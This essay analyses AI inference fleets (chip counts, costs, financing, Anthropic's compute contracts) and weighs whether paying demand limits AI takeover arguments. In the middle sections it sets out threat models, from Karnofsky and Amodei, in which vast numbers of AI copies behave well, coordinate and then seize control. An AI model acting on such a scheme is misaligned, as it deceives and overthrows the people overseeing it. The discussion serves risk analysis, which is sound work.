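# Paying demand as a limit on AI inference capacity, and what it means for AI takeover arguments

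## What an AI inference fleet is and who pays for it

An AI inference fleet is all the installed computer chips that are running trained AI models at a given time. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, as opposed to training it. The size of the fleet limits how many copies of a model can work at once, where a copy is one running instance that can work on a task independently of the others. Some arguments about AI takeover, the possibility that AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, depend on very large numbers of copies. One reply is that companies build only for as many copies as customers will pay for. Both the arguments and the reply depend on what the hardware does, how people measure it and who pays for it.

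### Training, inference and tokens

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, chips run the model on enormous amounts of text, measure how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. Inference uses the weights, without changing them, to produce answers. The model reads and writes in tokens, units of about four characters of English, and the industry also measures usage in tokens.

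AI chips answer a prompt in two stages. First, they process the whole prompt in parallel and store intermediate results in memory. Then they write the reply one token at a time, reading the model's weights from memory again for each token. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI chips and data centers, works through both stages in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Its example is Kimi K2.6, an open model whose trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Reading 500 gigabytes to write one token for one user would waste most of the rack's capacity. Operators therefore serve many users in a batch, so that each pass through the weights produces a token for every user in the batch.

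Epoch calculates the batch size beyond which adding users no longer raises a rack's total output. For prompts of 8,000 tokens and replies of 1,000, a batch of B users needs about 1.5 × B milliseconds of arithmetic and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds of moving data. The rack can do both at once, so the batch takes as long as the slower of the two. Moving data is slower until the batch reaches about 870 users, so adding users up to that point raises total output. Beyond it, arithmetic is slower, and a larger batch only makes everyone wait longer. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the limit falls to 130 users.

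A chip therefore does not run a fixed number of copies. After adjusting the model to fit measured runs, Epoch AI estimated that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, could write 20 billion tokens a second with short prompts, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens, which are typical of some agents (models that work through long tasks in many steps). At 35 tokens a second per copy, the slowest speed the estimate allows, the same hardware could run between 14 million and 570 million copies, depending on prompt length.

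Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, so Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes AI chips as processors for both. For leading chips, the median time between release and the last frontier model trained on them was 3.9 years, and they remain in wide use for other work afterward.

Training and inference hardware is not fully interchangeable. Large training runs benefit from having very many chips on one site, whereas a single rack can hold and serve a trillion-weight model. Some chips are also now designed specifically for inference, and these may be poor at training. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) cites Nvidia's Rubin CPX as an early example and predicts more. But general-purpose chips from a training cluster can still serve customers, so a developer can enlarge its inference fleet without buying anything, though this leaves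 fewer chips for research.

### Three units for one fleet

People measure fleets in computing power, electricity and money. The usual unit of computing power is the H100-equivalent, the performance of one Nvidia H100, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips to this unit by dividing their peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. These ratios are based on chip specifications, and real performance can differ.

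Developers and utilities tend to disclose electrical power, in gigawatts. Power figures need some care, because a data center draws roughly twice as much as its chips alone once servers, networking and cooling are running. The measure in money is capital spending, which is what companies spend on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Epoch AI puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, at one time the largest known, at about 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion. That works out to about $50,000 and 1,600 watts per H100-equivalent.

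Those ratios change as chips improve. OpenAI has disclosed that its power capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Over those two years, the company's power capacity grew between nine- and tenfold and its computing power about seventeenfold. Computing power per watt therefore rose by about a third each year, close to the 40% annual gain in energy efficiency that Epoch reports for leading chips.

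Spending on AI chips and the electricity they need grow at about the same rate, because the watts per dollar of chips have stayed roughly flat. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, faster than the longer-run pace of a doubling every two and a half years. Capital spending at the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, has grown by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Together, these rates imply that the computing power they can buy grows about 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49). This estimate is rough because capital spending also covers buildings, and some of it has nothing to do with AI. So a forecast that spending will rise by 70% may be equivalent to a forecast that computing power will more than double.

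Even H100-equivalents can understate how fast a fleet's output grows. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compared chips using an index that also includes memory and the links between chips. By that measure, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity alone grew 2.6 times.

### Present scale

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that chip makers had sold AI computing power equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million was running. The stock had tripled during 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, compared with about six in 2023. The total must be much higher by now, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts shipments of Google's TPU chips by one supplier, Broadcom, at 2 million H100-equivalents in the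 third quarter of 2026 alone.

### Where a customer's dollar goes

Suppose a software firm pays Anthropic a dollar to use its models. Computing is an AI developer's largest cost. It made up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading companies with a known breakdown, according to Epoch AI's January 2026 analysis. If Anthropic spends in the same proportions, a little over half of the dollar goes to computing. Part of that pays for answering the firm's requests, and part pays for research and training the next model.

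Most of this money is rent. Anthropic and OpenAI own very few of the chips they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, either hyperscalers or neoclouds (newer companies such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI chips). The cloud company spends part of the rent on electricity and staff, and uses what remains to recover the cost of the chips and the building that houses them. The chip maker has already been paid. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers. It pays TSMC in Taiwan for nearly all of its chip fabrication, and buys memory from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. If the cloud company borrowed to buy the chips, part of the rent goes to a lender as interest and repayment. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that a data center or a cluster of chips may serve as collateral for such debt, and that outside investors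 sometimes own part of a site through a joint venture.

The cash moves in nearly the opposite order. Lenders and shareholders put up money, the chip maker receives it, and customers pay last, possibly years later, because a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for what they built with the cash their businesses brought in. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a projection from June 2026 that capital spending at the five largest would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would have to draw on savings or outside finance.

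Developers' bills have grown just as steeply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Epoch AI estimates, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the figure for 2025. When revenue doesn't cover these bills, investors pay the rest.

Payments often take other routes. A customer can buy access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through a hyperscaler's own service, in which case the cloud company supplies the chips and the developer takes a share of the revenue. Google fills several roles at once, since it designs chips, owns data centers, develops models and sells access to all of them. At Meta, advertisers often pay, because much of the company's computing power is used to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

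### Who owns the chips and who rents them

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the world's total. According to Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, the developers whose models attract the most attention mostly rent their computing power or are divisions of a larger company that owns it.

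| Developer | Computing power used (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceXAI |

The five total about 6 million, less than half of what was running worldwide at the time. The rest went to smaller developers, companies running open models, and systems that recommend content or generate images, among other things.

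Owners also rent from one another. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and resells it to its own customers, and Meta has signed cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. In 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. A count by owner and a count by user can therefore assign the same chips to different companies, and adding the two counts would include those chips twice.

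### Announced, installed, powered and in use

Figures for AI capacity also count chips at different stages, from announced to deployed. Announced capacity is a plan or a contract. Meta's Hyperion site, for instance, should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of the largest data center known in November 2026. Press reports often combine planned and existing capacity. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, gave a total of about 12 million H100-equivalents for more than 60 large sites in July 2026, but some were still under construction. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids this problem by sorting Nvidia chips into deployed, installing and announced.

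A chip that has been sold may not be running yet. It can pass through a server assembler before it reaches its owner, and then somebody has to install it. In May 2025 CoreWeave said installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it said a matter of weeks. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. If they take two quarters, only about 12 million were.

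Installed chips also need electricity, and they sit idle where the grid cannot supply it. Chips with power may not always be in use, and those in use run below their rated speeds. When Epoch AI fitted its inference model to measured runs, the chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. The inference fleet also excludes chips used for research and training. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its computing power to serve users and the other half for research and training. If that split held in December, when OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents, its inference fleet was around 850,000 H100-equivalents.

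## The argument from numbers of AI copies, and the reply from paying demand

Many accounts of AI takeover involve superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The numbers argument holds that AI systems with roughly human abilities might be enough, because there could be so many of them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He assumed that AI systems would turn on people and coordinate with one another, and asked whether they could win. He concluded that any group with human-like skills and a population close to humanity's would threaten civilization, even if it could act only through the internet.

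### How many copies one training run implies

Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the brain. He assumed a system that arrives around 2036, takes 10^30 operations to train and uses 10^14 operations a second to run. The computing power that trained the system could then run it for

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.

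A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to about 317 million copies running for a year each. Karnofsky compares the total to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Copies can also work around the clock, more than four times the hours of a full-time employee.

The number of copies that can run at once depends on how long training took. If it took a year, the hardware used for training can run 317 million copies at a time. If it took three months, the developer must have had four times as much hardware, which could run almost 1.3 billion.

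The result also depends on how much compute it takes to run a copy. Cotra's central estimate was ten times Karnofsky's figure, and substituting it alone would cut the total to 32 million copy-years. But her central estimate of training compute was also higher, and Karnofsky notes that using all her central assumptions would give more copies, at a later date.

Training computation and copy numbers tend to rise together. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* explains that a larger model needs both more computation per token and more training data, so the computation needed to train a model grows roughly as the square of the computation needed to run it. A model that takes ten times as much computation to run takes about a hundred times as much to train, so its training budget could run ten times as many copies. If human-level AI took only 10^28 operations to train,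 the same rule would give about 32 million copy-years instead of 317 million.

Running the 317 million copies in Karnofsky's scenario at once would take about 3.2 × 10^22 operations a second. An H100 is rated at about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so the copies would need about 16 million H100-equivalents, even if every chip runs at full speed. That is about as many as were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and nine times as many as OpenAI was using. At the New Carlisle site's cost of roughly $50,000 per H100-equivalent, this hardware would cost about $800 billion, though chips should be much cheaper by 2036.

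### Where customers come in

The developer can run the first few hundred million copies without customers, because it already has the hardware from training. But somebody had to pay for that hardware, and private investors would hardly put up hundreds of billions of dollars without expecting AI to earn the money back.

Karnofsky expects the population to grow from there to billions and describes several ways this could happen. AI systems could do paid work and use the proceeds to buy or rent more chips, which requires customers. They could make money by trading in financial markets, which requires only someone to trade with. Or they could find ways to run more copies on the same chips, which requires no revenue.

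Epoch AI gives a reason this kind of growth could speed up. A developer with twice the computing power can run twice as many copies and also train a larger model that gets more out of each unit of inference. Output then more than doubles if prices hold steady. But prices may fall as AI output grows, so revenue may grow more slowly than the number of copies.

Karnofsky also expects companies to create huge numbers of copies of AI systems and use them throughout the economy, because this is profitable. So he accepts much of the link between numbers and economic use, but he doesn't find it reassuring. In his scenario, AI systems behave well while their numbers and responsibilities grow, and then act together when they have a good chance of winning.

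### Amodei's version

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a more recent version of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He describes a future model that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Its developer could reuse the training hardware to run millions of instances, a number he says matches projected cluster sizes for about 2027. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks readers to imagine how a national security adviser would respond to 50 million such people appearing somewhere in the world. He thinks this country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

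Amodei's scenario needs fewer copies than Karnofsky's because each copy is faster and more capable. Five million instances at ten times human speed could do as much thinking as 50 million people, although experiments, factories and other software would still slow them down. The scenario doesn't depend on the model having sold anything. Amodei considers a takeover attempt a real risk, but he doesn't think it is inevitable, or even probable on theoretical grounds.

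### Expensive copies and unmanageable workforces

Both versions assume that running a copy takes little computation compared with training the model. That was a safer assumption in 2022 than it is now, because developers have since found that models do better on hard problems when they use more computation per task. The philosopher Toby Ord worked out some consequences in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). If a developer reaches a given level of ability by using 100 times as much inference instead of training a larger model, its hardware can run only 1% as many copies. This would reduce Karnofsky's 317 million copies to about 3 million.

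Ord adds that the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace, in which case they couldn't immediately earn a profit to spend on renting more chips. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* applies this point to Karnofsky's scenario, which it finds much less plausible if the first human-level systems cost as much to run as OpenAI's o3 model did at its high setting, about $3,000 a task. High costs may only delay the large numbers of AI copies, though, since developers keep finding cheaper ways to reach the same level of ability.

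An early objection to Karnofsky's essay was that organizations could not quickly put hundreds of millions of new workers to use, even very good ones. A manager who suddenly gained a million staff would have to write job descriptions, set up a hierarchy and keep people from getting in each other's way. A million surveillance drones might be fairly easy to direct, but even a thousand analysts need careful organizing. New products also have to be designed, tested, approved by regulators and marketed, and the first developer might have only six months to two years before rivals caught up.

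This objection has some good replies. Research may divide neatly into separate tasks, AI systems could manage other AI systems, and companies will have had years of practice with weaker models. The objection is also about how quickly people can profit from AI workers, and copies trying to seize power wouldn't need to bring a product to market. So it mainly weakens the part of Karnofsky's argument in which AI earnings pay for billions more copies, and has less force against the copies that run on the original training hardware.

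### The demand argument in six premises

The demand argument starts from the question of who would pay for so many copies. The proposed answer is paying demand, meaning AI use that customers pay for at prices meant to cover its cost. The argument also relies on economic embedding, meaning how much ordinary production depends on AI and would suffer if someone switched it off.

| Premise | Evidence that would count against it |
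|---|---|
| 1. Companies and governments build AI capacity only where they expect customers to pay for it. | Large fleets built for military or strategic reasons, or paid for out of other profits with no return in view |
| 2. Payments large enough to fund a very large fleet require wide use of AI across the economy. | A few buyers or a single industry paying for most of the fleet, or developers earning enough by putting the copies to work themselves |
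| 3. If revenue disappoints, the fleet stops growing. | Building that continues through a shortfall, or a fleet that keeps growing on a flat budget |
| 4. Large fleets therefore exist mainly in economies that already rely on AI. | A very large fleet in an economy that could switch it off at little cost |
| 5. Takeover needs a large fleet. | A realistic route to takeover for a small number of copies |
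| 6. Economies that rely on AI are harder to take over. | Signs that reliance gives AI systems useful access, or makes people unwilling to switch them off |

If all six premises hold, an economy with enough AI copies for a takeover will usually be able to resist one. The first three premises support the fourth. The last two are needed to get from a claim about where chips are to a claim about safety from takeover.

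Because a dollar buys more chip performance every year, a company with a flat budget still adds more computing power each year than it did the year before. Premise 3 is therefore too strong. Disappointing revenue would have to greatly reduce spending before the fleet stopped growing.

There is also a gap between premises 4 and 6. Copies work over the internet, so a fleet in one country can act in any other, including one that uses little AI and may have no large fleet of its own. Premise 6 therefore has to hold for every economy the copies can reach, including those that never paid for them.

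### Who has argued for which parts

Several people have defended parts of the demand argument, but none of the works discussed here puts all six premises together.

Amodei comes closest on the first three. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if it expected a country of geniuses within a few years. Amodei replied that developers have to commit to data centers a year or two before they need them. Anthropic had begun the year with about $10 billion in annualized revenue, which had been growing tenfold each year. If that continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion a year at the end of 2027. But if Anthropic bought computing power on that assumption, it would go bankrupt if revenue came to $800 billion, or if growth was fivefold instead of tenfold.

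He also explained that developers don't put all their computing power into training because, without revenue from customers, they couldn't raise money or buy more computing power the next year. He was much less sure how quickly the economy would adopt powerful AI than how quickly developers would build it. He thought the gap between a country of geniuses and trillions of dollars in revenue might be one or two years, though five was conceivable.

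Patel objected that real geniuses wouldn't need outside customers. If banks and drug companies didn't want to hire them, they could start their own companies or work on improving AI. This directly challenges premise 2, since the money would come from what the copies produced and not from wide adoption. Amodei answered that extra research computing brings diminishing returns, that new drugs still have to go through trials and approval, and that a developer whose geniuses arrived a year late would be bankrupt before they could help. His answer gives a company good reason to be cautious before the geniuses exist, but it is less convincing once they do, because by then the developer has the hardware and can see what they can do.

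Amodei accepts that expected revenue limits how much a company builds, and he also worries about millions of AI copies. These views are compatible because a fleet limited by revenue can still be large enough to be dangerous.

An online comment, *Have you considered the quantity of inference silicon required?*, comes close to premises 1 and 5. In its example, an AI needs $100 million of chips to do the work of ten exceptionally able people. At $10 million per worker, companies would have to spend enormous sums on chips before there were enough AI workers to matter, and that spending would give the world a warning. A reply cites a model of AI progress in which training costs about 13 orders of magnitude more than running the AI for one human working year. One training budget would then cover about ten trillion working years, compared with about 1.4 billion on Karnofsky's figures. With estimates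 this far apart, the cost of running a copy matters at least as much as how much customers are willing to spend.

Premise 6 has the least support in these works. The argument for it is that wide use of AI brings many competing systems and experience of how they fail. Karnofsky takes nearly the opposite view, because in his main scenario AI systems gain their opportunity to take over by working throughout the economy. He also rejects premise 5 and thinks a world with few AI systems running could be even more dangerous.

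### A strong version and a weak version

In its strong version, Premise 4 means that no large fleet exists without embedding, and a single clear counterexample would refute it. The weak version is only that large fleets are more likely where the economy relies on AI, so one or two counterexamples would be only slight evidence against it.

Whether the strong version is true also depends on what counts as large. If the threshold is Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of human-level copies, the strong version may well be true so far. If the threshold is Amodei's millions, the hardware may already exist, since the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could run at least 14 million copies of one current open model. The strong version would then be true only if the economies with those chips already relied on AI in 2025.

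The weak version is easier to defend but offers less reassurance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy that relies on AI has a 90% chance of having a large fleet, and that a takeover would then succeed 5% of the time. The overall risk is 4.5%. Suppose an economy that doesn't rely on AI has only a 10% chance of having a large fleet, but a takeover would then succeed half the time. Its risk is 5%. Large fleets are nine times as likely in the first economy, but the two risks are almost the same because a takeover by a large fleet is ten times as likely to succeed in the second.

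## How expected revenue turns into installed chips

Two premises of the demand argument are that companies build capacity where they expect customers to pay, and stop building when revenue falls short. But someone has to commit to new capacity a year or two before chips can run in it. The fleet of chips running in late 2026 therefore depends largely on what people expected in 2024 and 2025, and bad news about revenue today will have little effect on the fleet in 2027.

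### From a forecast to a running chip

A developer starts by forecasting how much its customers will use in two or three years. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a slow-growth case near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If Anthropic's estimates are sound, growth should exceed that case about nine times in ten.

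A developer that overestimates demand pays for idle chips. If it underestimates demand, it risks losing customers to competitors (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026) or has to rent chips at short notice. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity that cost far more than its multi-year contracts. This spending was the larger of the two reasons the company gave for swinging from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

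Once it has a forecast, the developer signs a contract for capacity that often doesn't exist yet. Anthropic does this 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The company that will own the building or the chips then uses the contract to seek loans. Raising the money can take only a few months. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found that investors assembled much of the debt for it in early 2026.

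The buyer then waits for chips, which take several months to make and package, and waits longer when the factories are sold out. Large orders also arrive in stages. For one Anthropic order of Google's TPU chips, lenders expect to release the money in about 16 installments over a little more than a year, as the racks are delivered.

A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so construction usually has to start before the chips are ordered. Anthropic shortened the wait by leasing space at five sites from developers who already controlled land, permits and power connections. A new grid connection can take several years in crowded regions, and some of Anthropic's planned sites will have their own gas-fired generators. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes warns against confusing contracted capacity with capacity that has power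 and permits. When a site is late, the AI company has to limit usage, turn customers away or buy scarcer capacity elsewhere.

Installation takes a few weeks to three months, and then the chips can serve customers. These stages overlap, so adding up their times would overstate the total. Anthropic's plan of November 2025 had its first racks in place by August 2026, and lenders expected to pay out $24 billion of the $34.5 billion for chips by summer 2027. Most of the chips should therefore arrive within about 20 months of the announcement.

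Anthropic deliberately commits to buildings early and to chips late. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data center's cost, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), so a developer that learns of weak demand after leasing a building but before ordering chips can still avoid most of the expense.

### What one data center has to earn

Suppose a lender paid the full $35 billion cost of New Carlisle, the 1.1-gigawatt Anthropic-Amazon site, and wanted the money back in equal yearly payments. With cost C, interest rate r and a useful life of n years, each payment is

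C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

At a 10% annual rate over five years, the yearly payment is $35 billion × 0.264, or about $9.2 billion, before power and staff. The table gives the payment under other assumptions.

| Interest rate | 3-year life | 5-year life | 7-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $13.1 billion | $8.3 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 10% | $14.1 billion | $9.2 billion | $7.2 billion |
| 15% | $15.3 billion | $10.4 billion | $8.4 billion |

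Interest rates across this whole range are realistic. Investors accepted 5.75% on most of the debt for Anthropic's TPUs, while CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded around 15% in November 2026, according to the industry analyst Nick Patience. How long the chips last matters more than the interest rate. Raising the rate from 10% to 15% adds $1.2 billion to the annual payment over five years. If the chips become worthless after three years instead of five, the annual payment rises by $4.8 billion.

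Assuming the whole site wears out in five years overstates its yearly cost, because buildings and power equipment last much longer than chips. If 80% of the money went on equipment with a five-year life and the rest on a building with a 20-year life, the yearly payment at 10% would be $8.2 billion. Electricity would add only about $0.6 billion a year, assuming the site uses 1.1 gigawatts all year at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

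$9.2 billion a year is about $1.50 per hour for each of the site's 700,000 H100-equivalents. If customers pay for only half of those hours, the price has to be $3 per hour. The developer renting the site also has salaries and other bills to pay. Computing took about 58 cents of every dollar of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). At that ratio, a developer would need about $16 billion of yearly revenue to support this one site.

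### Why orders can fall while revenue rises

Equipment lasts for years, so a company only has to buy enough to cover growth and to replace what it retires. Orders for equipment therefore depend on how fast demand is growing and much less on how large it is. Economists call this the accelerator principle, and John Maurice Clark described it in 1917. If a company needs k dollars of equipment for each dollar of yearly revenue R, and retires a share d of its equipment each year, then

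orders = k × (R this year − R last year) + d × k × R last year.

Suppose that k is $3 and d is 20%, and that revenue rises from 100 to 200, 300 and then 350.

| Year | Revenue | Equipment needed | For growth | For replacement | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 | | | |
| 2 | 200 | 600 | 300 | 60 | 360 |
| 3 | 300 | 900 | 300 | 120 | 420 |
| 4 | 350 | 1,050 | 150 | 180 | 330 |

Revenue rises by a sixth in year 4, but orders fall by more than a fifth. Revenue would have had to reach 380 to keep orders at 420. If revenue stayed at 350 in year 5, orders would fall to 210, all for replacement.

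So chip makers' sales can fall in a year when AI use is still growing, and a drop in sales would be weak evidence that customers were losing interest. The fleet still grows in year 4, from 900 to 1,050, even though the company spends less than in year 3. At the recent 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar, the 330 spent in year 4 buys as much computing power as 492 would have bought the year before, so the company adds more computing power than it did in year 3.

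The long wait for capacity makes the swings larger. Suppose the company must place its year 4 order in advance and expects revenue to grow by another 100. It orders 480, which brings its equipment to 1,200, but revenue grows by only 50, to 350, and requires only 1,050. If revenue grows by 50 again in year 5, the company already has the equipment it needs and orders only 240 for replacement. Orders halve even though revenue grew by the same amount in both years. With a perfect forecast, the orders would have been 330 and 360.

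The simple formula assumes that a company has all the equipment it needs at the start of each year. A company that has been turning customers away would keep ordering to catch up, even as growth slowed.

### Paying for capacity whether or not it is used

Anthropic disclosed its orders for computing capacity in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator on October 26 before selling shares to the public, and in amendments in November. As of the November 10 amendment, it had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031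 and 2045.

Those dates imply average bills of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent on computing at an annual rate of about $39 billion, so the contracts it has already signed would roughly triple its computing bill. If computing continued to take 58% of revenue, the company would need about $200 billion in annual revenue.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had signed for about $10.8 billion of future purchases, little more than 1% of what Anthropic has since committed to suppliers. Premise 1 holds here in that Anthropic expects customers to pay, but nearly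 all of the building is based on that forecast.

Some of the contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer pays for a minimum amount of capacity whether or not it uses it. Suppose a developer has agreed to pay $10 billion a year for a site that opens in 2028, but realizes in 2027 that the site will bring in only $6 billion a year. If it could cancel for free, canceling would save it $4 billion a year. Under a take-or-pay contract, it owes the $10 billion a year either way, so turning down the capacity would only lose it the $6 billion in revenue. The supplier also has good reason to finish the site, because the payments start only when it delivers.

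Not all of Anthropic's contracts are this firm. Tully counts seven agreements worth $630 billion. About 70% of that amount is spending Anthropic can't cancel. Sean gives the terms for the three largest cloud companies, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives those for a May 2026 agreement with SpaceX, and Patience describes two deals with smaller suppliers.

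| Supplier | Amount | How firmly Anthropic is bound |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Pays the difference, and can cancel only over a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Can cancel over a breach, or for capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX (May 2026 agreement) | Nearly $45 billion | Either side can leave with 90 days' notice |
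| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | The deal depends on financing that nobody has yet found |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion | Anthropic may leave, because Lambda missed a lease deadline |

A contract also binds only as long as the buyer can pay. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and Patience reports that the company's share sale in November raised about $81.3 billion more. Leaving aside salaries and other costs, this money would cover the contracted bills until about the end of 2028 even if customers paid nothing. A company whose revenue vanished would act before then, using every exit clause it had and trying to renegotiate its other contracts. But in a milder shortfall, the firm contracts would stay in place, and the capacity they cover would keep arriving for years.

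Anthropic can also put off some of its bills. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic's Google-designed chips, has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion for chip rent at 9% interest, with the interest added to the debt rather than paid in cash. A dollar of rent postponed for five years at that rate becomes a debt of $1.54, so the arrangement keeps chips running through a period of weak revenue but leaves Anthropic with larger bills later.

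The longest contracts are for power and buildings. Some run for 20 years, while Anthropic's leases on Broadcom equipment run for five. When the first chips wear out, Anthropic will still owe rent on the building whether or not it replaces them. New chips then have to earn back only their own cost, so replacing chips is easier to justify than building a new site.

So premise 3 needs a time limit. When revenue falls short of expectations, a company can quickly stop signing new contracts, but its fleet of chips may keep growing for two years or more under existing ones.

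### Who lends against a forecast

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, a tiny fraction of its commitments. Other companies borrow to build, relying on its promise to pay. Epoch AI's August 2026 study examined whether enough lenders would accept those terms, using the $50 billion plan that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion.

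A separate company, set up only for this purpose, buys more than a gigawatt of TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It borrows $34.5 billion to buy the racks and repays its lenders from the rent. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and it covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. The other $4.5 billion has no such guarantee and is repaid last. Its lenders charge 8.5%, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part. Broadcom's guarantee is worth at most that difference of 2.75 percentage points to lenders, because part of the difference compensates for being repaid last.

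The buildings are financed in a similar way. Project companies at five sites have borrowed about $15.2 billion, mostly before construction began, to provide 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. A neocloud called Fluidstack will rent the sites and supply them to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The debt for one site, Lake Mariner in New York State, still carries 7.75% interest, probably because construction could run late and Google's guarantee has limits.

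Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Investors lent more than five times Anthropic's yearly revenue at the time, some without a guarantee from a larger company. Anthropic's revenue then grew about fivefold by May 2026, so the same financing structure should be able to support much larger projects.

But the study covers one unusually successful company, and Broadcom guaranteed 87% of the chip debt. The study also predates the tightening of credit in autumn 2026. The companies involved want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, they would have to borrow close to $700 billion for the chips alone. Broadcom would then have to guarantee far more than it has so far, or lenders would have to take on more of the risk.

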